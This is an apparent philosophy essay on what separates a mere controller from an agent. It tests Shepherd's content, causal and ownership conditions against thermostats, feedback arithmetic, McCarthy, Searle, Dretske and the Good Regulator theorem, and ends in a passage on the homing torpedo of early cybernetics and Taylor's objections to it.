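# Goal-directed control and agency: what separates a controller from an agent

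## The question and three proposed conditions

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. A man who coughs to get a waiter's attention is acting, but if he coughs because a crumb has gone down the wrong way, the cough just happens to him. Human beings are the usual example of agents, but many other things steer towards a particular result. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees, a cell keeps its internal chemistry within limits, and the brain regulates the early stages of vision without the person doing anything. Engineers and biologists say that such systems exercise control. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, uses the word "control" in much the same sense, but adds that such a system "may not qualify as an agent". If that is right, an agent has something that a mere controller lacks, and philosophers disagree about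 what it is.

### What a control system is

Shepherd defines a control system as a system, or a part of one, whose behaviour we can model by naming one or more goal-states and the processes that drive the system towards them. The thermostat's goal-state is a room at 20 degrees, and its process is switching the heater on or off when the sensor reads too low or too high. Engineers call the chosen value the set point. Physiologists use the same scheme for the body. In what Walter Cannon called a homeostatic system, a corrective process starts when a measured quantity departs from a reference value.

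Engineering definitions can be narrower. Caltech's chapter summary for Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* limits control to algorithms and feedback in engineered systems, which would exclude the cell. Shepherd's definition includes living systems too. It is easy to satisfy because it depends only on whether the description fits the system's behaviour. A goal-state is any condition the processes drive the system towards, whether or not anything inside the system represents that condition. Taken literally, the definition might even cover a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

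That looseness does little harm to Shepherd's project, which is to explain what it is for an agent to exercise control, rather than a non-agent or a sub-system of an agent. Shepherd's earlier paper, *The contours of control* (2013), holds that anything that cannot exercise some degree of control over something is not an agent. All agents are therefore controllers, but the thermostat casts doubt on whether all controllers are agents.

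### The three conditions

When an agent exercises control, on Shepherd's account, the agent's behaviour serves a mental state, or a package of such states. Not just any state will do. Shepherd letters the requirements (a) to (c), but names make them easier to follow:

1. The content condition: the state represents something as to be done or brought about. In other words, it sets out a goal.
2. The causal condition: the state helps to produce that result, or at least an attempt at it, by moving the agent towards the goal. This must not be an accident. The state has to have its effect at least partly because its content lays out a way to proceed.
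3. The ownership condition: the state belongs to the agent, and not to some sub-system of the agent.

Shepherd's example is a basketball player taking a shot. Suppose she intends to turn square to the basket, find the rim, aim a little past its front edge, follow through and score. Her intention sets a goal, getting the ball in, so it meets the content condition. It also causes her body to move, and her movements come in the order they do because she intended that order, so it meets the causal condition. (If the intention had merely unnerved her, and the ball had flown out of her shaking hands and through the hoop, philosophers would call the causation deviant.) Finally, the intention to score belongs to the player, not to her visual cortex or the muscles of her wrist.

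Shepherd calls a state of the relevant kind a plan-state. The term covers more than intentions. Urges and motor representations can be plan-states, and Shepherd leaves open whether desires, emotions, pains and some perceptual states also qualify. Nor does a plan-state need anything like a sentence in it: a plan might take the form of a mental map or an image. What it does need is a certain structure, which Shepherd borrows from the philosopher Myles Brand. Brand models a plan as an ordered triple:

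Φ = ⟨A, h, g⟩

Here A is a set of types of action, h orders them by showing which depend on which, and g identifies which of the results are the goals. For the basketball player, A contains turning, looking, aiming and following through, h puts the turning before the aiming, and g picks out the made shot. Brand includes g because two people can share the other two elements and still have different plans. If you bake a cake to have one, and I follow the same recipe to test it, we go through the same steps, but a dry, tasteless cake is a failure for you and may be a useful result for me.

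A plan can be as short as a single step, such as moving left. Shepherd holds that a goal alone is not a plan, and adds two restrictions that matter for simple systems. First, the system must be able to carry out at least part of the plan. Second, there is little reason to call a simple system's inner state a plan-state unless it has the function of producing behaviour that resembles what it represents. Success comes in degrees, depending on how closely the behaviour matches the plan. For example, a basketball player who means to score without the ball touching the rim, but scores off the rim, comes close to matching the plan.

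The ownership condition is the least developed of the three. In the 2013 paper, Shepherd required only a state with the right content and the right causal role. He adds ownership in the book, concedes that the requirement is "shifty", and relies for now on an intuitive grasp of which states belong to a person. Intentions, beliefs and fears count as states of the person, while states of the early visual system and states that regulate the updating of long-term memory do not. This rests on an older distinction between the personal level, where we describe what a whole person does, and the sub-personal level, where we describe what the person's parts do.

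Using the conditions to sort agents from other controllers goes beyond what Shepherd does with them, and it raises another difficulty. In the book, the conditions describe what a mental state must be like for an agent's controlled behaviour to serve it, and Shepherd offers no exact definition of agency. The ownership condition also contains the word "agent". Anyone who uses it as a test has to explain what it is for a state to belong to a system as a whole without assuming that the system is an agent, or the test will be circular.

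### Three uses of the word "agent"

Part of the disagreement about whether thermostats are agents comes from the word "agent", which is used most broadly in artificial intelligence. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used textbook, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors or a display. Seen from outside, such an agent is a function f: P* → A, which assigns an action to every possible history of inputs. Thermostats easily meet this definition, and Roli's *Intelligent agents*, lecture slides based on the book, lists them next to humans and robots. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents Situated in Environments*, also call a heater's thermostat an agent and say that it has embedded preferences, though it arguably does not know it has them.

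For these writers, calling a thermostat an agent is a choice about how to model it. Russell and Norvig describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They note that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when given "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help us understand calculators. Poole and Mackworth treat even a dog's goals as a modelling choice. It may be useful to model a drug-sniffing dog as having goals, but unnecessary to do so for a dog that is only part of the surroundings.

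Within this broad class, however, Russell and Norvig make a distinction close to Shepherd's content condition. A simple reflex agent uses fixed rules to go straight from its current input to an action; Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, give the thermostat as a standard example. A goal-based agent holds information about the outcome it is to reach and uses it to select actions. If the goal changes, an automated taxi with a goal-based design needs only a new destination, whereas a taxi that runs on reflex rules needs new rules about where to turn. Russell and Norvig use this distinction to sort agents into types, while Shepherd's condition could be used to exclude some of them from agency. Adlam and colleagues require much more than Shepherd does, reserving the word "agent" for systems that can model their world, compare the likely consequences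 of different actions and reliably take the best one.

Philosophers of action usually define agency more narrowly than the textbooks do. On the standard conception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is something that can act intentionally. This view owes most to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. It allows for unintentional actions, but only as by-products of intentional ones. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar counts as your action because you turned on the light intentionally. According to the standard theory, which builds on Davidson's work, an action is intentional because the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states, typically desires, beliefs and intentions, make the action reasonable from the agent's point of view, and they cause it in the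 right way when no deviant causation is involved.

Shepherd's content and causal conditions derive from this theory, and some of the objections to it apply to them too. One objection is that the theory requires too little. David Velleman pointed out that people can disown the desires that move them, and argued that in such cases the causes of the action do not amount to the agent's taking part in it. Alfred Mele replied that the agent does take part, though in a defective way, and that a theory of intentional action need not also be a theory of self-control or autonomy. Mele's answer seems better if the aim is to find the minimum conditions for agency rather than to describe its fullest form. The objection that the theory requires too much is more relevant to thermostats and cells. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the mental states in question, which would make human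 beings the only agents we know of.

Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed the notion of minimal agency in 2009 in reaction to that sort of demand. On their account, an agent must maintain itself and regulate its interactions with its environment, but it need not represent anything. They count bacteria as agents.

Some of the disagreement over what counts as an agent may be verbal, because the word has three uses. A thermostat is an agent in the engineer's sense but may not be one in the philosopher's. Jeff Sebo came close to treating the whole dispute as verbal at a symposium on agency in May 2026. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that Sebo advised against asking whether AI systems are "really" agents, and in favour of asking which capacities matter for the moral or conceptual question at hand. Shepherd's method allows for much of this. The book offers what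 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, a sharpened concept that may depart from ordinary usage if it picks out something important and is useful for theory. People can still disagree about whether the three conditions mark a real and useful boundary.

### The trouble with starting from people

The standard theory began with human beings who act for reasons, and this may have skewed the discussion. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers trying to say what is special about agency have tended to take human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of anything more elementary. Pacherie's earlier entry on action in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives examples of purposeful behavior: a cat pouncing on a mouse, a bird building a nest, a zebra grazing and an infant reaching for a toy. If an intentional action requires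 reasons, practical reasoning or conscious awareness, all four may fail to act, and so may an adult who does something out of habit or on impulse. The focus on human action is widespread, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action shares it, though the entry notes that other philosophical traditions question the assumption behind it.

This complaint applies less to Shepherd than to Davidson. A plan-state can be an urge, can consist of one step and can take the form of an image, so the cat and the infant have a fair chance of meeting Shepherd's conditions. But Shepherd's opening illustrations are a sushi chef, a tennis player and a basketball player, and the conditions describe what is in place when such people perform well. Someone who believes that a bacterium acts will suspect that the conditions require representation because of the examples Shepherd chose.

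### Why the conditions need test cases

A healthy adult represents goals and acts because of what she represents. The states that move her are her own, she is alive, and other people predict her behavior quite well by treating her as rational. Every theory of agency counts her as an agent, so her case cannot help us choose between them. For that we need cases that have some of these features but not others.

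The thermostat is a useful test of the content condition because its setting clearly helps to bring about the temperature it is set to, but may not represent anything. The classic case for the causal condition is a climber whose intention to let go of a rope unnerves him and loosens his grip. The pupil of the eye, which narrows in bright light, bears on the ownership condition because the control happens inside a person but may not be hers. Other cases test rivals to the three conditions. A homing torpedo tests the idea that purpose is only a matter of behaviour, a swimming bacterium tests the idea that agency comes with life, and a chess computer tests Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Software agents, including those built on language models, combine these features in ways that nobody had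 in mind when the theories were developed.

Because Shepherd is offering an explication, an odd result in one case does not refute a condition outright, but counts against it and must be weighed against what the condition explains elsewhere. Cases can also show that the list omits something. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that an agent needs some unity of purpose, meaning that its actions should not keep undoing what it was trying to achieve with others. At a buffet, someone who wants both to eat and to keep the respect of friends has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way. Shepherd's conditions do not require this, at least not explicitly. They apply to one state, or one package of states, at a time, so a system could meet them repeatedly even if its actions kept undermining one another.

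## The thermostat and what its setting represents

A thermostat drives a room towards a temperature that anyone in the room can set by turning a dial. If the position of the dial represents a goal, then a common household device meets Shepherd's content condition. To judge whether it represents one, we need to know exactly what the dial does.

### How feedback holds a temperature

Suppose that a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. At 20°C indoors and 0°C outdoors, it loses 2,000 W. The room's temperature stops changing when the heater supplies as much heat as the room loses. If T is the temperature of the room, T_out the temperature outside and P the heater's power in watts, that happens when

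P = 100 × (T − T_out)

A heater that has no thermostat and always gives 2,000 W might keep a room 20 degrees warmer than the air outdoors. The room would then settle at 20°C when it is 0°C outside, and at 10°C when it is −10°C outside. Someone who saw the room only on the milder day might think the heater was aiming at 20°C.

A thermostat uses negative feedback. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, divides such a controller into a part that senses the temperature, a comparator that finds the gap between the sensed value and a reference value, and a part that turns this gap, the error, into output. In a proportional controller, the output is a fixed multiple of the error. With a set point of 20°C and 400 W per degree of error,

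P = 400 × (20 − T)

At 0°C outside, heat supplied equals heat lost when 400 × (20 − T) = 100 × T. That gives 8,000 = 500 × T, so the room settles at 16°C and the heater runs at 1,600 W. At −10°C outside, the balance is 400 × (20 − T) = 100 × (T + 10), so the room settles at 14°C and the heater runs at 2,400 W. A ten-degree fall outdoors now lowers the room temperature by two degrees, instead of ten as before.

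However, the room never reaches 20°C, because a proportional controller produces heat only when there is an error. At 20°C the heater would be off and the room would start to cool. Raising the multiple shrinks the shortfall (at 1,900 W per degree, the room would settle at 19°C on the milder day), but no finite multiple removes it. In a real room, where heat takes time to reach the sensor, a very high multiple can also make the temperature swing up and down.

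Integral action removes the shortfall. The controller keeps a running total of the error over time and adds heat in proportion to that total:

P = 400 × (20 − T) + k × (running total of 20 − T)

Here k is a positive constant. While the room is below 20°C, the running total grows, and so does the heat it contributes. If the room overshoots, the errors turn negative and the total shrinks. The temperature can settle only when the total stops changing, which requires an error of zero. The room therefore ends up at 20°C in either weather, provided the heater is powerful enough. The proportional term is then zero, and the running total accounts for all the heat: 2,000 W when it is 0°C outside and 3,000 W when it is −10°C.

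| Heater | 0°C outside | −10°C outside |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 20°C, using 2,000 W | 10°C, using 2,000 W |
| Proportional control | 16°C, using 1,600 W | 14°C, using 2,400 W |
| Proportional and integral control | 20°C, using 2,000 W | 20°C, using 3,000 W |

Yin points out that a thermostat's output follows the weather even though the thermostat senses only the room's temperature, which hardly changes.

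Many household thermostats are cruder than this and only switch the heat on or off, for example on at 19°C and off at 21°C. With a 4,000 W heater, the heat would be on about half the time on the milder day and three quarters of the time on the colder one, averaging the same 2,000 W and 3,000 W. Older mechanical thermostats do this switching without subtracting one number from another. A strip made of two metals bends as the room cools until it touches a contact and closes a circuit, and turning the dial moves the contact.

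### Where the goal-state is in the equations

With integral control, the goal-state is easy to find, because 20 is both the number in the controller's equation and the temperature the room settles at.

It is harder to identify a goal-state for the other two heaters. The fixed heater's equation, P = 2,000, contains no temperature. The room still settles at one, but only as the marble settles in its bowl, and that temperature shifts degree for degree with the outdoor temperature. The proportional controller has a set point of 20°C but brings the room to 16°C or 14°C. Someone judging by behaviour alone would take those temperatures to be its goal-states.

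The proportional controller's equation does not single out 20°C. The expression 400 × (20 − T) equals 1,600 + 400 × (16 − T), which describes a controller that aims at 16°C and adds a constant 1,600 W. Both descriptions fit the same device at every temperature. We call 20°C the set point because the manufacturer printed "20" at that place on the dial and the person who turned the dial wanted 20°C. An integral controller is harder to redescribe in this way, because rewriting its equation around 19°C would mean adding a term that grows forever. Its workings therefore give us some reason to say that it aims at 20°C in particular, but they don't settle whether anything inside it represents 20°C.

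### McCarthy's case for beliefs, and Searle's reply

In a toilet tank, a float rises with the water and closes the valve when the tank is full. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, mentions that most tanks have a line marking the best water level, and that the owner can change the actual level by moving the float nearer to the valve or further from it. The line represents a level to the owner, but the tank would fill to the same height without it. The float's position sets the water level, and that position is only a distance along a rod. On a thermostat, the printed numbers correspond to the line, and the position of the contact corresponds to the position of the float.

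In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) argues that we can legitimately ascribe beliefs and a goal even to a thermostat. He considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He ascribes three possible beliefs to an on-off thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. Its one goal is that the room should be OK. McCarthy ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

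McCarthy admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that the example is partly a provocation. But he thinks the beliefs we ascribe to a machine should be fairly consistent, change sensibly with what it senses, and make its behaviour a reasonable way of pursuing its goals. We should also ascribe as few beliefs as possible, which rules out ascribing any to a stone. Cars are more complicated than thermostats, but McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them.

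Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is useful when something breaks. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, the question was whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or another mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. McCarthy would even say that a thermostat still knows the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so helps the person repairing it.

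These examples have the structure that representation requires, since the belief could be false and a stuck valve would leave the goal unfulfilled. But they show only that the vocabulary of beliefs and goals is useful to us. That may be enough on an instrumentalist view, which holds that it is right to ascribe mental states whenever doing so yields good predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, most supporters of the standard theory of action are realists, who also require the system to have the right internal states with the right content. Shepherd's content condition is most naturally read in the realist way, which would require McCarthy to show that the system has such states.

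John Searle thought the whole idea absurd. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols, without understanding any of them. In the same paper, Searle says that we naturally speak of thermostats as perceiving changes in temperature because our tools are extensions of our purposes, but that this is only a metaphor. He asks the reader to consider what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. They would need content and conditions under which they were true, and they could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. (Searle later told the story of asking McCarthy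 what the thermostat in his house believed and hearing the same three beliefs, an anecdote that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints.)

Searle says that he is asserting this, not arguing for it. He also takes McCarthy to be committed to the view that telephones and light switches have beliefs. McCarthy denied this in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), and defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats with the example of a child who learns that holding a candle under a thermostat will fool it into "thinking" the room is too hot. The child is correctly using concepts they already have. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1: nobody would invent a number system just to count collections that small, but it would be odd for the system to leave those numbers out.

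Some items on Searle's list favour the thermostat. One is "direction of fit": a belief is supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to change to match a desire or an intention. A thermostat has something of this pattern, since its sensor changes to match the room and the room changes to match its setting. The list also includes nervous and superstitious beliefs, but requiring a system to be capable of those might exclude many animals.

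Searle's remark about our purposes is more promising, but it does not show that thermostats represent nothing. A fuel gauge that reads full when the tank is empty misrepresents the fuel level, even though its function comes from the manufacturer. A thermostat with a candle under it misrepresents the room's temperature in the same sense. Its setting might likewise have content, as a written instruction to keep the room at 20°C does, even though that content comes from people. Shepherd requires the state to be mental, but the content condition itself does not specify where the content must come from.

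### Dretske on who did the wiring

Fred Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives a reason to care where content comes from. Ludwig (1993) summarises and then criticises the account in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*. A state indicates that something is so if the probability that it is so is one, given that state and certain fixed background conditions. As long as nobody interferes, a certain bend in the metal strip indicates a certain room temperature. Indication cannot be false. If a candle bends the strip, the strip does not indicate the room's temperature at all. A representation has to be capable of being false, so Dretske adds function to the account. An inner state represents something when it has the function of indicating it, and it can be false because a state can fail to perform its function. The state acquires that function when some process recruits it to cause an output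 because of what it indicates.

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, also distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is the event that comes just before an effect and regularly brings it about. Structuring causes are the events that make a triggering cause produce the effect it does. In Ludwig's example, a thermostat turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68°F (20°C). The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is somebody's wiring of the thermostat to the heater, which explains why the fall turns on the heater and not the washing machine.

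An animal's learned behavior has a different kind of structuring cause. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on. Pressing the bar while in that state brings food, so training strengthens the link between the state and the pressing. The state came to control the rat's paw because of what it indicated, and nobody had to notice what it indicated or arrange the connection.

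The designer of a thermostat chose the metal strip because it bends with temperature, but that fact affected the wiring only through her beliefs. If she had wrongly believed that some other strip bent with temperature, she would have wired that one in the same way. The rat's training could not have gone wrong in this way, because a brain state unrelated to the light would not have reliably led to food.

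This helps with the sensor, but the content condition is about goals. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* reports that Dretske used the thermostat to illustrate both belief and desire, since its indicator registers the temperature but turns on the furnace only if the room is colder than the desired temperature. Yet the setting indicates, if anything, where somebody last turned the dial, not the temperature of the room. Dretske has a separate account of the simplest desires, such as the rat's desire for food. On Ludwig's summary, a pure desire for some result is the tendency to build a link between an indicator and a movement when the movement brings that result. A thermostat has no such tendency, because a warm room never strengthens or weakens any connection inside it. If an electrician wired it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would go on cooling a freezing room until someone repaired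 it.

*Folk-Psychological Explanations* more generously describes a thermostat as "wanting" the room to be warmer and "thinking" that closing the switch will warm it, with both verbs in quotation marks. The miswired thermostat counts against this description too. Nothing in the device would differ if closing the switch made the room colder, so nothing in it corresponds to the thought about the switch. Yin grants the thermostat more than Searle would, accepting that the set temperature represents a future state, but makes the related point that this setting contains no information about how the system should behave.

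If borrowed content is enough, the setting may technically meet the content condition, because it represents 20°C as the temperature to be brought about. But it is not a plan-state, which requires at least one step as well as a goal, and the thermostat's only step is in its wiring, not its setting. The content also has no effect of its own inside the device. The position of the contact explains when the circuit closes, and we need to mention 20°C only to explain why somebody put the contact there. Kim Sterelny argues that we can sometimes explain behavior equally well by replacing desires with drives, which need not represent anything, and the thermostat seems to be a clear case.

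Ludwig raises several problems for Dretske's account as a general theory of acting for reasons. If someone had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain what he did by his reasons, although he would have no history of learning. A belief also has no fixed effect on behavior. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back or start plotting your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want, so it is hard to see how that belief could get its content from being recruited to cause one kind of movement. Finally, a state acquires its function only once it already causes the movement, so the function cannot explain why the state causes it. At most, what the state indicated earlier explains that.

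I find the five-minute man the most damaging of these, because he suggests that a history of learning is not necessary for having reasons.

 The contrast between the rat and the thermostat survives, though, since what the rat's brain state indicated earlier still helps to explain the rat's wiring. The insult even adds to the contrast, because a thermostat's state has only the one output that its wires allow. (Software that learns is another matter.)

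### Does good control require a model?

The title of Conant and Ashby's (1970) paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, suggests that every good controller must contain a model of the thing it controls. If their famous theorem shows this, then a good thermostat represents something, whatever we decide about its dial.

Their set-up has a system with states S, a regulator with responses R, and an outcome Z that depends on both, so that Z = ψ(R, S). The system's states occur with fixed probabilities, and the probabilities p(R|S) describe how the regulator responds to each of them. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when it minimises the entropy of the outcomes:

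H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that minimizes entropy gives one fixed response to each state of the system, so its behavior is a mapping h: S → R from states to responses.

The heated room shows how the proof works. Let S be the temperature outside, either 0°C or −10°C. A regulator that responds to 0°C with 2,000 W and to −10°C with 3,000 W always produces a room at 20°C, so the entropy is zero. Now suppose that at 0°C it chooses between 2,000 W and 3,000 W with equal probability. The room is then sometimes at 20°C and sometimes at 30°C, so the entropy rises. In general, if a regulator's responses to a single state lead to different outcomes, we can lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common. An optimal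 regulator therefore always produces the same outcome for a given state. It might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as unnecessarily complex.

The "model" in this example is a table with two rows, and it falls well short of a representation. It need not contain any information about the system. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the best regulator may give the same response to every state. In a cave where the weather made no difference, a heater left at one level could be the best regulator. The theorem also does not specify a particular goal. A heater that responded to 0°C with 3,000 W and to −10°C with 4,000 W would hold the room at 30°C, and the entropy of the room's temperature would be just as low. The same post borrows an example from Daniel Scholten of a thermostat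 that reliably heats a room to 350°F.

A model that just maps states to responses cannot be wrong about the world, because it only records what the regulator does. A regulator that responded to −10°C with 2,000 W would have a different table and regulate worse, but it would not have a false belief about the weather. A map of Paris, by contrast, can get the city wrong and still be a map of Paris. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original claim false if "making a model" means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them.

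It is also doubtful whether the theorem covers room thermostats. In the comments on the explanatory post, Richard Kennaway objected that an ordinary thermostat senses the outcome, the temperature of the room, and not the disturbance outside. Others replied that one could divide the process into time steps, with each action depending on the previous reading, but Kennaway rejected this as a poor description of a continuous loop. Conant and Ashby had considered such controllers, and held that an error-controlled regulator still receives information about disturbances through the system, but can never be perfect because the error has to come first. Even with integral control, the room must cool a little before the heater responds. When icy air blows past a cow, by contrast, its nervous system senses the cold at the skin and generates heat before its blood has cooled.

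Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general result by changing what "model" means. An observer first chooses a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The controller is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of joint states of controller and environment, call it K, that lies wholly inside the good set and that the two never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each state x of the controller as the belief that the environment is in one of the states

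ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in K}

Virgo and colleagues show that these attributed beliefs always change consistently with what the controller senses and does. In their framework, an observer can also attribute beliefs about an environment other than the real one, so the beliefs can be mistaken in a way that Conant and Ashby's mapping cannot.

But the theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. The observer must therefore attribute to it one belief that never changes, and Virgo and colleagues suggest not taking that interpretation very seriously. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change in detail as clues come in. An on-off thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. The room could be at almost any temperature between 19°C and 21°C whether the switch is on or off, so the belief attributed to the thermostat hardly changes.

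The theorem also assumes a goal. Virgo and colleagues say explicitly that the observer supplies the good set, and that this observer might be a robot's designer or a biologist with a hypothesis about an animal's evolution. Even a rich model of the room would only describe how things are or might be, while the content condition requires a state that specifies how they are to be.

### Does controlling something require wanting something?

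Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, defines control in terms of what the controller wants. Roughly, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. If thermostats want nothing, as Dretske's account implies, then on this definition a thermostat does not control the temperature of a room. The householder controls it using the thermostat, which is a controller only in a loose sense.

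The word "whichever" in the definition supports this reading. A thermostat set to 20°C can bring the room to that temperature, but only the person at the dial can choose 17°C instead. Yin similarly distinguishes organisms from the control systems people have built so far, because the user sets a thermostat's reference value, whereas an animal has its own reference values, which others can influence only indirectly, such as by depriving it of food.

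We could instead use "wants" loosely, so that having a set point is enough for wanting. Dennett might not object, since he treats ascribing desires as a strategy for predicting behaviour. The thermostat would then fully qualify as a controller, but saying that it "wants" a temperature would add nothing to the engineer's description.

Dennett's definition of control doesn't help much in deciding which controllers are agents, whether "wanting" is read literally or loosely. If it is literal, every controller has desires by definition, which settles most of the question in advance. If it is loose, the definition includes the thermostat but doesn't distinguish it from the householder. Shepherd defines control without mentioning wants and then asks what an agent adds, which seems better for this purpose. Dennett's definition works best as an account of the control that agents have.

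The proportional controller is an awkward case for anyone who defines control in terms of wanting. With its dial at 20°C, it holds the room at 16°C on the milder day and 14°C on the colder one. If it wants 20°C, it never gets what it wants, and if it wants 16°C, it fails whenever the weather changes. Even without settling what the controller wants, an engineer can say that it cuts the weather's effect on the room to a fifth.

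## The homing torpedo and purpose defined by behaviour

There is only a weak case that a thermostat's setting is a goal the thermostat itself represents. That would not matter if a system's purpose depended only on its behaviour. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defended a view of this kind in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), and gave a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine with a purpose. Their paper helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

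### The wartime problem

In September 1940, with German air raids on Britain at their peak, the mathematician Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. As Najafi and Galison (2003) recount in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Wiener spent the next few years on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. A bomber flying at 100 metres per second travels 1,500 metres in the 15 seconds a shell might take to reach it, so the device had to predict the aircraft's future position from tracking data.

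The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the work of systems that reduce the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be. Engineers had long built such systems, including the governors that keep steam engines at a steady speed. Applying the idea to animals and people as well was new in 1943.

### Sorting behaviour from the outside

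Rosenblueth and colleagues begin by describing a "behavioristic" study, which looks only at the changes an object makes in its surroundings and how these depend on what happens to the object. It leaves the object's structure to what they call a functional study. They then divide behaviour, which they define as any externally detectable change in a thing relative to its surroundings, four times.

Behaviour is active if its energy comes from the object itself. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the bird only steers using energy from the air. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal correct it along the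 way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it ends before a signal could travel from the snake's eye through its brain to its muscles. Teleological behaviour can also be predictive. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. The cat has to predict only the mouse's path, but someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

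| Behaviour | Active? | Purposeful? | Corrected by feedback? | Predictive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone in flight | No | | | |
| Clock running | Yes | No | | |
| Snake striking at a frog | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Amoeba following a source | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cat chasing a mouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Homing torpedo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on its design |

Whether the torpedo's behaviour is predictive depends on how it steers. Suppose a ship is 600 metres due north of the torpedo and moving east at 6 metres per second, while the torpedo runs at 10 metres per second. If the torpedo always points at the noise of the ship's propellers, it follows a curved path and catches the ship after about 94 seconds. If it predicts the ship's course and aims ahead, it reaches the ship in 75 seconds. A torpedo with no sensors, aimed at the same meeting point, would also take 75 seconds, but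 it would miss if the ship turned.

Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that a clock's behaviour is purposeful, even though somebody designed it for a purpose and it has its own supply of energy, such as a wound spring. Their reason is that its movement is not directed towards any final condition, since the hands reach twelve and carry on. They also deny that a gun's behaviour is purposeful. People usually fire guns at something, but they can also fire them at random, so hitting a target is not part of how a gun works. It is part of how a homing torpedo works, so they call the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful.

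Their main claim is that "teleology" should mean only that negative feedback controls the behaviour. The word had fallen into disrepute, they say, chiefly because people took it to imply that a future goal causes present behaviour. The torpedo's rudder turns because of the present gap between its heading and the direction of the ship, and the later collision plays no part in turning it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues add, rather obscurely, that purposefulness is independent of causality. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, thinks they most probably meant that purposes belong to the behavioristic study of a system and causes to the functional study. If so, their theory has no counterpart to Shepherd's causal condition, which concerns what an inner state causes.

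The weak point in the classification is the phrase "may be interpreted". "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that it is vague and defends it with an example from human action. When we decide to drink from a glass, it argues, we choose the purpose and not the muscle contractions, so the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not a matter of interpretation. That may be true, but a fact about what happens inside a person cannot support a definition based only on outward behaviour. Nor does the argument apply to a torpedo, which chooses nothing.

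### Taylor's objections and the reply

Seven years later, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked the definitions at nearly every step. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object is behaving whenever other things move around it. He also noted that the definition of a goal relies on the word "correlation", which the original paper uses only once and never defines. Taylor took it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relationship, and on that reading goals are everywhere. Even a clock, which was supposed to be the machine without a purpose, would have a goal if it ran down just as the post arrived, because it would have reached a final condition correlated in time with another event.

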